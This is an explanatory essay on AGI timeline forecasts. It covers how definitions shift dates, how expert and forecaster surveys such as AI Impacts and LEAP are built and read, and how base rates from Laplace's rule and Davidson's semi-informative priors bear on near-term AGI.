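# Is near-term AGI a reasonable prediction, and do online communities overweight doom?

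## What is being predicted, and who predicts it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and forecasters often use the term for quite different systems. Public debate also tends to conflate two predictions. The first is that AGI will arrive in the near term, which here means before the end of 2031, about five years from December 2026. The second is that AGI will cause "doom", meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to that outcome.

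The two predictions need separate evidence. A date for AGI depends on how fast capabilities improve and on what might slow them. Whether disaster follows depends on how well developers can control such systems, who holds them and how governments react. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) accept both predictions in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, and they write that companies are not on track to align such a system, or make it reliably pursue what its developers intend. The directors of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that Google DeepMind opened in September 2026, also think AGI is close. They name loss of control as a danger but write of building AGI so that its benefits "far outweigh any risks", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. A person could also, without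 contradiction, put AGI in the 2060s and still expect it to be lethal.

### How the definition moves the date

In the autumn of 2026, some people said AGI had already arrived, while others didn't expect it until the middle of the century. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and an early proponent of the term AGI, disagreed. He doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own standard, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term began in technical papers and its meaning has since shifted.

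In September 2026, Legg stood by his earlier estimate of a 50% chance that what he calls "Minimal AGI" would arrive by 2028, 凤凰网 reports. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, in The Decoder, describes his proposed test. A system must pass a broad suite of ordinary human tasks, and teams with full access to its workings must then spend months looking for a weak point and find none. "Full AGI", which also covers rare achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. If Minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, full AGI would come between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, so whether Legg's timetable counts as near-term depends on the kind of AGI. Legg first gave even odds for 2028 on his blog in 2011, according to *Google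 AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* in IBTimes UK.

The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecasts a much later date, 2050. LEAP is a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute defines the target as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This is a stricter standard than Legg's, which compares AI with a typical person. Panelists also had to forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first appears.

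A third forecast, in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), reads in full "AGI 2027." Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, publishes the report every autumn with a list of predictions for the coming year, and grades them a year later. The other eight predictions on the 2026 list describe events that an outsider could check for, such as a US state passing a particular kind of law. "AGI 2027" comes with no definition, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post, argues that nobody will be able to grade it. Lee contrasts it with a failed prediction from the year before, that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales coming from purchases by AI agents. That threshold made it possible to tell that the prediction had failed. "AGI 2027" has no such threshold, and by Brockman's reckoning it had come true before the report was published.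 Lee concedes that leaving AGI undefined may be the candid choice, since choosing a definition largely determines whether the prediction comes true.

Forecasts can depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. For the full automation of labor, it was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, attributes part of the wider confusion to forecasters predicting different stages. A capability can exist inside one company for some time before businesses use it widely, and the economy may change little until later still. Factories took decades to turn electric power into higher productivity, although software spreads much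 faster. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the definition of AGI used on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, is both too strict and too loose. The definition requires general robotic abilities, which lag behind the rest of AI, but doesn't require the ability to carry out long, independent projects or produce new scientific insights. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

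Still, definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. LEAP's bar is about as high, yet its median expert gives only a 25% chance by 2039. Part of the gap arises because LEAP adds conditions on cost and on the panel's agreement, and because its survey closed in May 2026, six months before the other forecast came out. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than a decade. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

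### Median, mode and conditional forecasts

One forecaster with one set of beliefs can honestly give several dates. Suppose someone spreads their expectations for AGI like this (the numbers are invented):

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 10% | 25% |
| 2029 | 8% | 33% |
| 2030 | 7% | 40% |
| 2031–2035 | 10% (2% each year) | 50% |
| 2036–2100 | 30% | 80% |
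| After 2100, or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 50%, is 2035. The mode is earlier than the median because the probability is concentrated in the next few years and then trails off across the rest of the century. The chance of AGI in the near term is 42%. A newspaper could accurately print either "expert's best guess is 2027" or "expert doubts AGI by 2031".

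*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes humans in 2027, and many people mistook the title for the authors' central estimate. In November 2025 the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

A conditional forecast gives a date or a chance on the assumption that something else happens. If the imaginary forecaster answers only for the cases in which AGI arrives by 2100, the 40% by 2030 becomes 40 out of 80, and the median moves from 2035 to 2030 with no change of mind. LEAP's 2050 is a figure of this kind. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and names 2050 on the assumption that it does. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and, from the panel's later figures, 60% by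 2065, so the plain median falls somewhere between those years. (The sum is rough, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers.)

Other forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The forecaster behind the invented 40% by 2030 might think a slowdown is 40% likely, and put the chance of AGI by then at 60% without one and 10% with one. Quoting only the 60% would overstate the forecaster's overall estimate by half.

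### Who makes the forecasts

Company leaders see new systems before anyone outside does. They also raise money and recruit staff on the promise of those systems, and people who doubt the technology seldom end up running an AI company. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Self-interest is a reason to discount such forecasts, though perhaps by less than instinct suggests. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, while most others underestimated the pace of progress.

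Published AI researchers understand the methods, and as a group they have less stake in any one company's success, though their field gains money and prestige from high expectations. Most specialize in a particular technique, which takes a different skill from judging where the whole field will be in ten years.

Superforecasters have top records in scored forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions. They know how to weigh evidence and express uncertainty as probabilities, but many know little about AI. They stand to gain a reputation for accuracy, which is a good incentive when a question resolves next year but a weak one when it may resolve in 2047.

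Specialist forecasting groups such as the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, follow the data closely and build explicit models. As Lee points out, outsiders can inspect those models and find any faulty steps. The groups' influence depends on AI being important, and people who doubt its importance rarely join. Some also want particular policies. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a marked slowdown in the same post that announces their dates, and a near date makes that call more urgent. This does not make the date wrong, but it is a reason to examine the model before accepting the date.

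Members of online communities are the hardest group to describe, because anyone can join. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI risk. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Reddit and X are general platforms. Members' expertise ranges from none to professional, and they are usually rewarded with votes, followers and standing among people who share their interests.

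Some of the forum material is careful, including on LessWrong, which has a reputation for alarm. In August 2025, the LessWrong member ryan_greenblatt examined the time horizon of AI systems in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. He found that it was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, and concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without the very large jumps he had thought possible.

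Forums and experts also overlap more than the labels suggest, so where a forecast was published is a weak indicator of its quality. Sarma and colleagues note that most of the literature on AGI forecasting is on blogs, discussion boards and prediction platforms, outside indexed journals. Lifland and colleagues now forecast AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything, a target that goes back to an earlier LessWrong post by Greenblatt. Eli Lifland leads the all-time rankings of RAND's forecasting platform and co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he belongs in at least two of these groups.

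### Where AI stands in December 2026

All of these people are extrapolating from AI systems that are already remarkable. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was one of a run of results described in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Humans still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. On software work, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success in May. Anthropic also reports that its model Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with researchers setting the tasks and supervising, according to *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich,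 2026).

Benaich also calls these abilities "spiky", and the DeepMind Institute's directors acknowledge that current systems fail at some basic tasks, though they expect the gaps to close soon. This unevenness is awkward for any definition that arranges abilities in ascending levels. Legg's scale places everyday competence at Minimal AGI and exceptional scientific achievement at full AGI, a higher level. Today's systems have solved mathematical problems that every human who tried had failed to solve, yet Legg does not think they have reached Minimal AGI.

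### Checking a forecast

Lee advises readers to look first at the method of grading, then at the definition, and then at the date. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026 is a good case to practice on because its full title includes the phrase "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI improves AI.

1. **What has to exist?** The main target is a superhuman AI researcher: AI so good that a company would choose it alone over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. This is narrower than AGI.
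2. **Who could tell?** The definition rests on a choice that a company might never face in practice, so outsiders would have to infer the answer.
3. **Which number is it?** The title has "will". The text has "likely" for the AI researcher, and 35–65% for AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.
4. **What does it assume?** No substantial deliberate slowdown, which is the very thing the authors recommend.
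5. **What is it based on?** Chiefly one estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, the authors' most aggressive model had given under 4% to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer. They published fast and warn of possible modeling errors.
6. **Who is speaking?** Forecasters with strong records and a public commitment to slowing AI down.

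Catastrophe comes last. An exact and well-supported date for a superhuman AI researcher would still leave open whether its developers could control it.

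## How to read surveys of experts and forecasters

A survey collects many forecasts, so one person's stake in the answer matters less than it does in an interview with a chief executive. Newspapers often report the result as a single year, such as 2047, and attribute it to "experts". That year depends on whom the organizers invited, how they worded the question, and how they combined answers that differ by decades.

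### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of these surveys and has polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organizers contact researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than choosing people they regard as experts. In 2016 and 2022, those venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Almost all the questions were the same in both years, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

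In 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal to its survey and invited everyone whose contact details it could find. That was around 20,000 people, of whom about 15% took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 results together in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider invitation list probably doesn't explain why the dates changed.

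AI Impacts asks survey respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), and when they will be able to do the same for every occupation (full automation of labor). For both questions, it tells respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore how quickly businesses would adopt the machines.

| Survey | Responses | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
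|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | No date in the summary | No date in the summary |

The 2024 results came out in 2026 in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title includes "sooner than we thought", but the summary gives no year for either milestone.

Not everyone in the "Responses" column answered the questions about dates. To fit more questions in, AI Impacts shows most of them to a random fraction of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered on HLMI and 774 on full automation. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote, though critics have sometimes taken the smaller numbers as a sign that people skipped questions they disliked.

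### From three guesses to one curve

Each survey respondent gives three pairs of numbers, each pairing a probability of HLMI with a number of years, rather than a full curve. AI Impacts asks a random half of them how many years it will be until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and asks the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers, to each person's three points. The curve gives a probability for every year, including years the respondent never considered. They then average everyone's probabilities for each calendar year. The headline date of 2047 is the year in which the averaged HLMI curve from 2023 crosses 50%.

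In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these steps matter. A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points, so some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Still, the pooled result barely changed when Adamczewski used flexible curves that matched every answer exactly.

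The pooling method has a larger effect. In an invented example, three people give HLMI a 5%, 15% and 85% chance of arriving by 2040. The average is 35%, but the median (the middle answer) is 15%. If the same people give 40%, 95% and 100% by 2080, the average is 78% and the median is 95%. Averaging therefore lets a confident minority raise the early part of the curve and a doubtful minority lower the late part. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he examined.

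Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse. In 2023, the mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000, because some respondents entered enormous numbers. The median was 70.

Adamczewski also merged the HLMI and full-automation answers, arguing that they describe nearly the same event. With median pooling, the combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The original HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. The two curves roughly agree about the end of the century, but their 20% dates are 17 years apart, and the early dates are the ones relevant to near-term AGI. On the HLMI curve, researchers in 2023 gave about a 20% chance that machines would outdo people at everything, including physical work, by 2031. They should have given AGI at least the same chance, since it covers only cognitive work. The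 combined curve puts the 2031 figure well below 20%.

Neither version is clearly correct. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that median pooling is an improvement and only moderate confidence in merging the two questions. He is much surer that a summary should show how far the experts disagree. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

### Why tasks and jobs got different dates

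The 69-year gap between the two dates in 2023 is hard to make sense of. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably also do every job. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. Yet the gap is more than 60 years in all three surveys for which both dates are available.

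Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. If the two milestones are the same event, the wording alone produced it, which psychologists call a framing effect. But the questions also differ in other ways. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". And before respondents gave a date for full automation, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured such a job may well name a later year than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

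Whether a survey gives people fixed years or fixed probabilities has a similar effect, and here the event is clearly the same. People given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for people given fixed years.

Someone with a settled view would give roughly the same date however the question was asked. Most of these researchers don't seem to have had one, and many were probably working out an answer on the spot. The narrow statistical margin around 2047 means that the organizers know the group's average answer to this wording quite precisely, but it is little evidence of how firmly anyone holds their answer.

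Press coverage has hidden the problem. Adamczewski found that the press has reported the HLMI date (2047) far more widely than the full-automation date (2116), although the researchers who ran the survey gave them equal prominence. A reader who has heard only 2047 has heard the earlier of two answers to what is arguably one question, and a skeptic could mislead readers just as badly by quoting only 2116.

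Changes over time are more reliable than the dates, because AI Impacts keeps the wording almost constant. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full-automation date moved 48 years earlier. The dates for all four named occupations also moved earlier. Even the 2023 fixed-years group, which gave later dates, expected HLMI sooner than the combined sample had a year before. Researchers changed their minds in a year that began just after ChatGPT launched.

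How far they changed them is less clear. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the full-automation date moved 28 years later, which is strange if both reflect the same expectation. The raw answers are somewhat steadier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, reported a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of full automation, and by 2023 the median was 70 years.

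### The people who did not answer

AI Impacts got responses from 15% of the people it contacted, which is an ordinary rate. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median was 26%, and surveys with invitation lists as long as this one could expect about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers by a team at University College London (UCL) had a response rate of 4%. But a normal response rate can still produce an unrepresentative sample if the people who reply think differently from those who don't.

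In at least one documented case, a researcher read the survey questions and declined to take part. He was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Others have pointed to the organizers' ties to the AI safety community, which might attract worried researchers and put off the rest.

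Grace accepts that both things happen, but argues that neither happens often enough to matter much. The invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and response rates have been similar when it carried different logos and affiliations. AI Impacts also pays participants, typically $50, so that the survey attracts more than enthusiasts. About 15% of those who open the survey leave without answering anything, and 95% of those who answer at least one question finish it. Only 10.3% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs, so the share who work on AI safety is probably not much higher than that.

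Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents refuse for Dietterich's sort of reason, but doubts that so many do. If the figure is right, they make up 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of them would have given HLMI no chance of arriving by 2047, and the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did, the pooled chance by 2047 would fall from 50% to about 46%. That is a small change compared with the framing effects. For the pooled chance to fall below 30%, about half of all non-respondents would have to be committed skeptics who stayed away because of their views. That seems unlikely, although an informal poll can't rule it out.

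The differences that AI Impacts could measure point, if anything, the other way. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at only 84% of the average rate, and those who responded expected HLMI sooner, so a fully representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the people contacted.

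Grace's best evidence concerns extinction risk, not when HLMI will arrive. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as the whole sample, so worried specialists can't be responsible for that figure. This answers much of the criticism, which is mostly about the extinction results. Readers more interested in the dates would want the same comparison for the HLMI forecasts.

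### Are AI researchers the right people to ask?

Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may know little about the non-technical influences on progress. The UCL team, which surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, goes further. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, it says the answers are useful for showing how researchers currently perceive risk, not for making predictions.

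The same team told Tech Brew (2025) that there is "more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology" than among the prominent figures who dominate public debate. If so, hesitant and scattered survey answers may accurately show what the field knows. A confident date from one famous researcher might reflect only that person's temperament, even if it looks more impressive.

Researchers' forecasts seem to change less between surveys when the subject is close to their work. The 2023 survey also covered 39 specific tasks, such as coding a payment-processing website from scratch or folding laundry. For the 32 tasks that also appeared in 2022, the expected date moved earlier by one year on average, against 13 years for HLMI. Part of that difference is arithmetic, since a task expected within eight years can't move 13 years earlier. But researchers can also compare a payment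 website with existing systems, which they can't do for the automation of every job.

Grace describes the forecasts as rough estimates and a good reason to investigate further. Grace argues that a government deciding whether to regulate AI or speed it up is already betting on how the technology will develop, and may be relying on an official's unstated hunch. This is a fair defense of running the surveys, but it gives much less support to treating 2047 as a deadline, or as proof that nothing will happen before then. Todd found that AI experts underestimated recent progress, though by less than superforecasters did.

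### What the LEAP panel expects

LEAP avoids some of these weaknesses. Its superforecasters have a record of handling probabilities well. Because it surveys the same people repeatedly, a change in the results is more likely to come from people changing their minds than from a different sample. The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

The experts' date of 2050, as explained earlier, applies only if the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a slightly earlier middle year, 2047. (A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's post describes AGI differently from the strict standard in the question, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

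Multiplying each of the experts' conditional chances by 0.8 gives the overall chance, and with it an estimate of the plain median.

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The year in the 2057 row comes from working backward from an overall chance of 50%. That requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. This is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them reaches it in about 2057.

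The true curve may bend between those two years, and combining medians of separate answers can introduce a larger error. Suppose one of three experts gives AGI a 95% chance this century, and a 10% chance by 2039 if it comes at all. The second says 80% and 60%, and the third says 40% and 25%. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the experts' own overall chances by 2039 are 9.5%, 48% and 10%, with a median of 10%. With other numbers the error could run in the opposite direction, so we would need the individual answers to know its size and direction.

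The panel's answers imply a chance below 20% that AGI arrives before the end of 2031, since 2031 is eight years before 2039. The three published dates don't show how far below 20% the chance is.

The panel expects much faster progress on narrower measures. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI system will complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, succeeding 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the public 2037. An expert can consistently expect AI to do a day's programming by 2030 and to match strong professionals in every office job only by 2050, but must then believe that most of the difficulty lies outside software or in the last few tasks of each occupation. Anyone who expects programming skill to speed up everything else will find the 20-year gap too long.

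Superforecasters were ahead of the experts on both questions, which may surprise readers who think of them as the cautious group. Their average forecast had also risen more. Nine months earlier, the institute had asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Still, 74% of panelists stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

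### How quickly the answers go stale

A survey records what people thought on the day they answered, and publication can take a long time. Researchers answered the 2023 survey that October, and the journal version of the results appeared in October 2025. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for something more recent in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon, and they came out the following year.

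Delays like these matter when opinion moves fast. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* put HLMI 37 years away, compared with 45 years in the 2016 survey, so the expected date had barely changed. A little over a year later, the estimate had fallen to 24 years, or 2047. A newspaper quoting the 2022 survey's date in late 2023 would have reported the survey correctly but given a date 13 years later than researchers then expected. Anyone who quotes 2047 in December 2026 is reporting what researchers thought three years ago.

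Even LEAP, which surveys its panel every month, can go out of date. When the eighth wave opened, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success took a human about 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos. Panelists who had already replied had expected an increase of about that size to take eight months.

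Outdated answers don't explain all the differences between groups. Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, yet their February 2026 median of 2033 is far earlier than the date LEAP's experts gave two months later. The definitions differ, but the groups also find their forecasters in different ways. The institute recruits its panel, while anyone interested can join Metaculus, and people who expect AGI soon may be more eager to forecast it.

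The newest survey of researchers was about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of those questioned favor slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. This result doesn't show when they expect AGI. A researcher might want a slowdown because they think AGI is two years away, because today's systems already do harm, or because safety research needs several decades that it might not otherwise get.

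## How to set a base rate

Survey answers shift with the wording of the question, so forecasters often start instead with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Someone renovating a kitchen will usually get a better estimate from other people's renovations than from their own plan, because the plan leaves out problems such as late deliveries and burst pipes. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies this "outside view" to AGI. He imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop founded the field of AI. Since then, this person has learned only how much effort researchers have put in and that they have not yet built AGI.

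A base rate comes from a reference class, which is a set of comparable cases, and AGI fits into several. One class is ambitious technologies that a research field set out to build, and fields often succeed at this. Another is inventions that transformed the whole of working life, which have appeared perhaps twice in history. The base rate depends largely on which class a forecaster chooses.

### Laplace's rule of succession

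The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the success rate we would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

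For AGI, each year since 1956 is a trial, and all 70 have failed. The chance of success next year is therefore 1/72. The chance of failing for m more years is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × (70 + m)/(71 + m) = 71/(71 + m),

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That leaves a chance of m/(71 + m) that AGI arrives within m years, which is 6.6% for five years and 12.3% for ten. When Davidson did the same sum with 64 failures, he got 20% by 2036.

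He thinks this is too high. Before any trials, the rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first one, so anyone applying it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The rule's results also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first decade rises from 91% to 99%.

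### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson addresses this by choosing a more realistic first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying. If that probability is 1/N and the record still includes one imaginary success, the chance of AGI in the next m years after n failed years is m/(N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. After 70 failed years, Davidson's central choice of 1/300 gives a chance of 5/374, or about 1.3%, over the next five years, which is four-fifths lower than Laplace's rule gives.

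Davidson consulted four reference classes to choose that number. The last column of this table shows the formula's result for the five years from December 2026.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 1.3% to 4.0% |
| High-impact technology that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 2.9% |
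| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 2.5% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 2.0% |

Davidson considers the ambitious technologies the most informative comparison. He lists 11 past successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so his conservative figure allows for them. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. He calls all four arguments "fairly weak".

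The 70 years of failure also matter less when the starting estimate is low. Under Laplace's rule, they reduce the chance of success in the next year from 1/2 to 1/72. If the chance starts at 1/300, they reduce it only to 1/370, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries has little reason to be surprised that it isn't here. Davidson concludes that an estimate below about 5% by 2036 has to come from a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years, rather than mainly from the failure so far.

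Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a percentage increase in the total work done by researchers, or in the computing power used to train the largest systems. He expected both to grow quickly, so these definitions put more trials in the coming years. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researchers and 15% with computing power. After weighting the versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

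Even the starting date involves judgment. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, counting from 1956 gives an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, gives 12%. Someone could argue for counting from 5000 BC because people have tried to automate their work since then. That gives 0.2%, or 5% if each year counts in proportion to its technological progress.

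A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer on LessWrong, rejects the whole approach, arguing that AGI research has no clear-cut "first trial" and that nobody could sensibly assign a probability to one. Davidson agrees that research isn't a series of identical trials, but argues that the choice of inputs affects the result far more than this assumption does. When he modeled AGI as a sequence of steps that had to be completed in order, the yearly chance of AGI started much lower than in the simple model but came within a factor of two of it after a few decades. That answers the objection to the mathematics, but the first-trial probability is still largely a matter of intuition.

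### The record of AGI predictions

Early AI researchers were much more optimistic than Davidson's isolated observer. Herbert Simon, who had attended the Dartmouth conference, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another attendee, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued at the time that the early progress would stall, and it did. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses both the Dartmouth conference and Dreyfus's critique as case studies.

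*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a larger sample, drawn from a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Experts made 62 of them, and others, such as journalists and writers, made 33. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

The data partly support the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. Among experts, 21 of 62 predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 (39%) among non-experts. A forecast at that distance makes the forecaster's work seem relevant but is unlikely to embarrass them during their career. The data give little support to another popular theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be tested against this theory fell within five years of the forecaster's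 expected death.

The experts' predictions were spread as widely as everyone else's, and both sets looked much like the 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this because experts tend to perform well on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and people forecasting AGI get no feedback. The samples are small, though, and similar spreads don't prove that the experts were no more accurate, which nobody can check until AGI arrives.

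The failures are also weaker evidence about the date of AGI than they appear. Until AGI arrives, every prediction that comes due will fail, whether the true date is 2030 or 2130. Those 15 predictions all failed because AGI hadn't arrived, so they aren't 15 separate pieces of evidence. Laplace's rule already counts the years without AGI, so lowering its estimate again because Simon was wrong about some of those years would count them twice.

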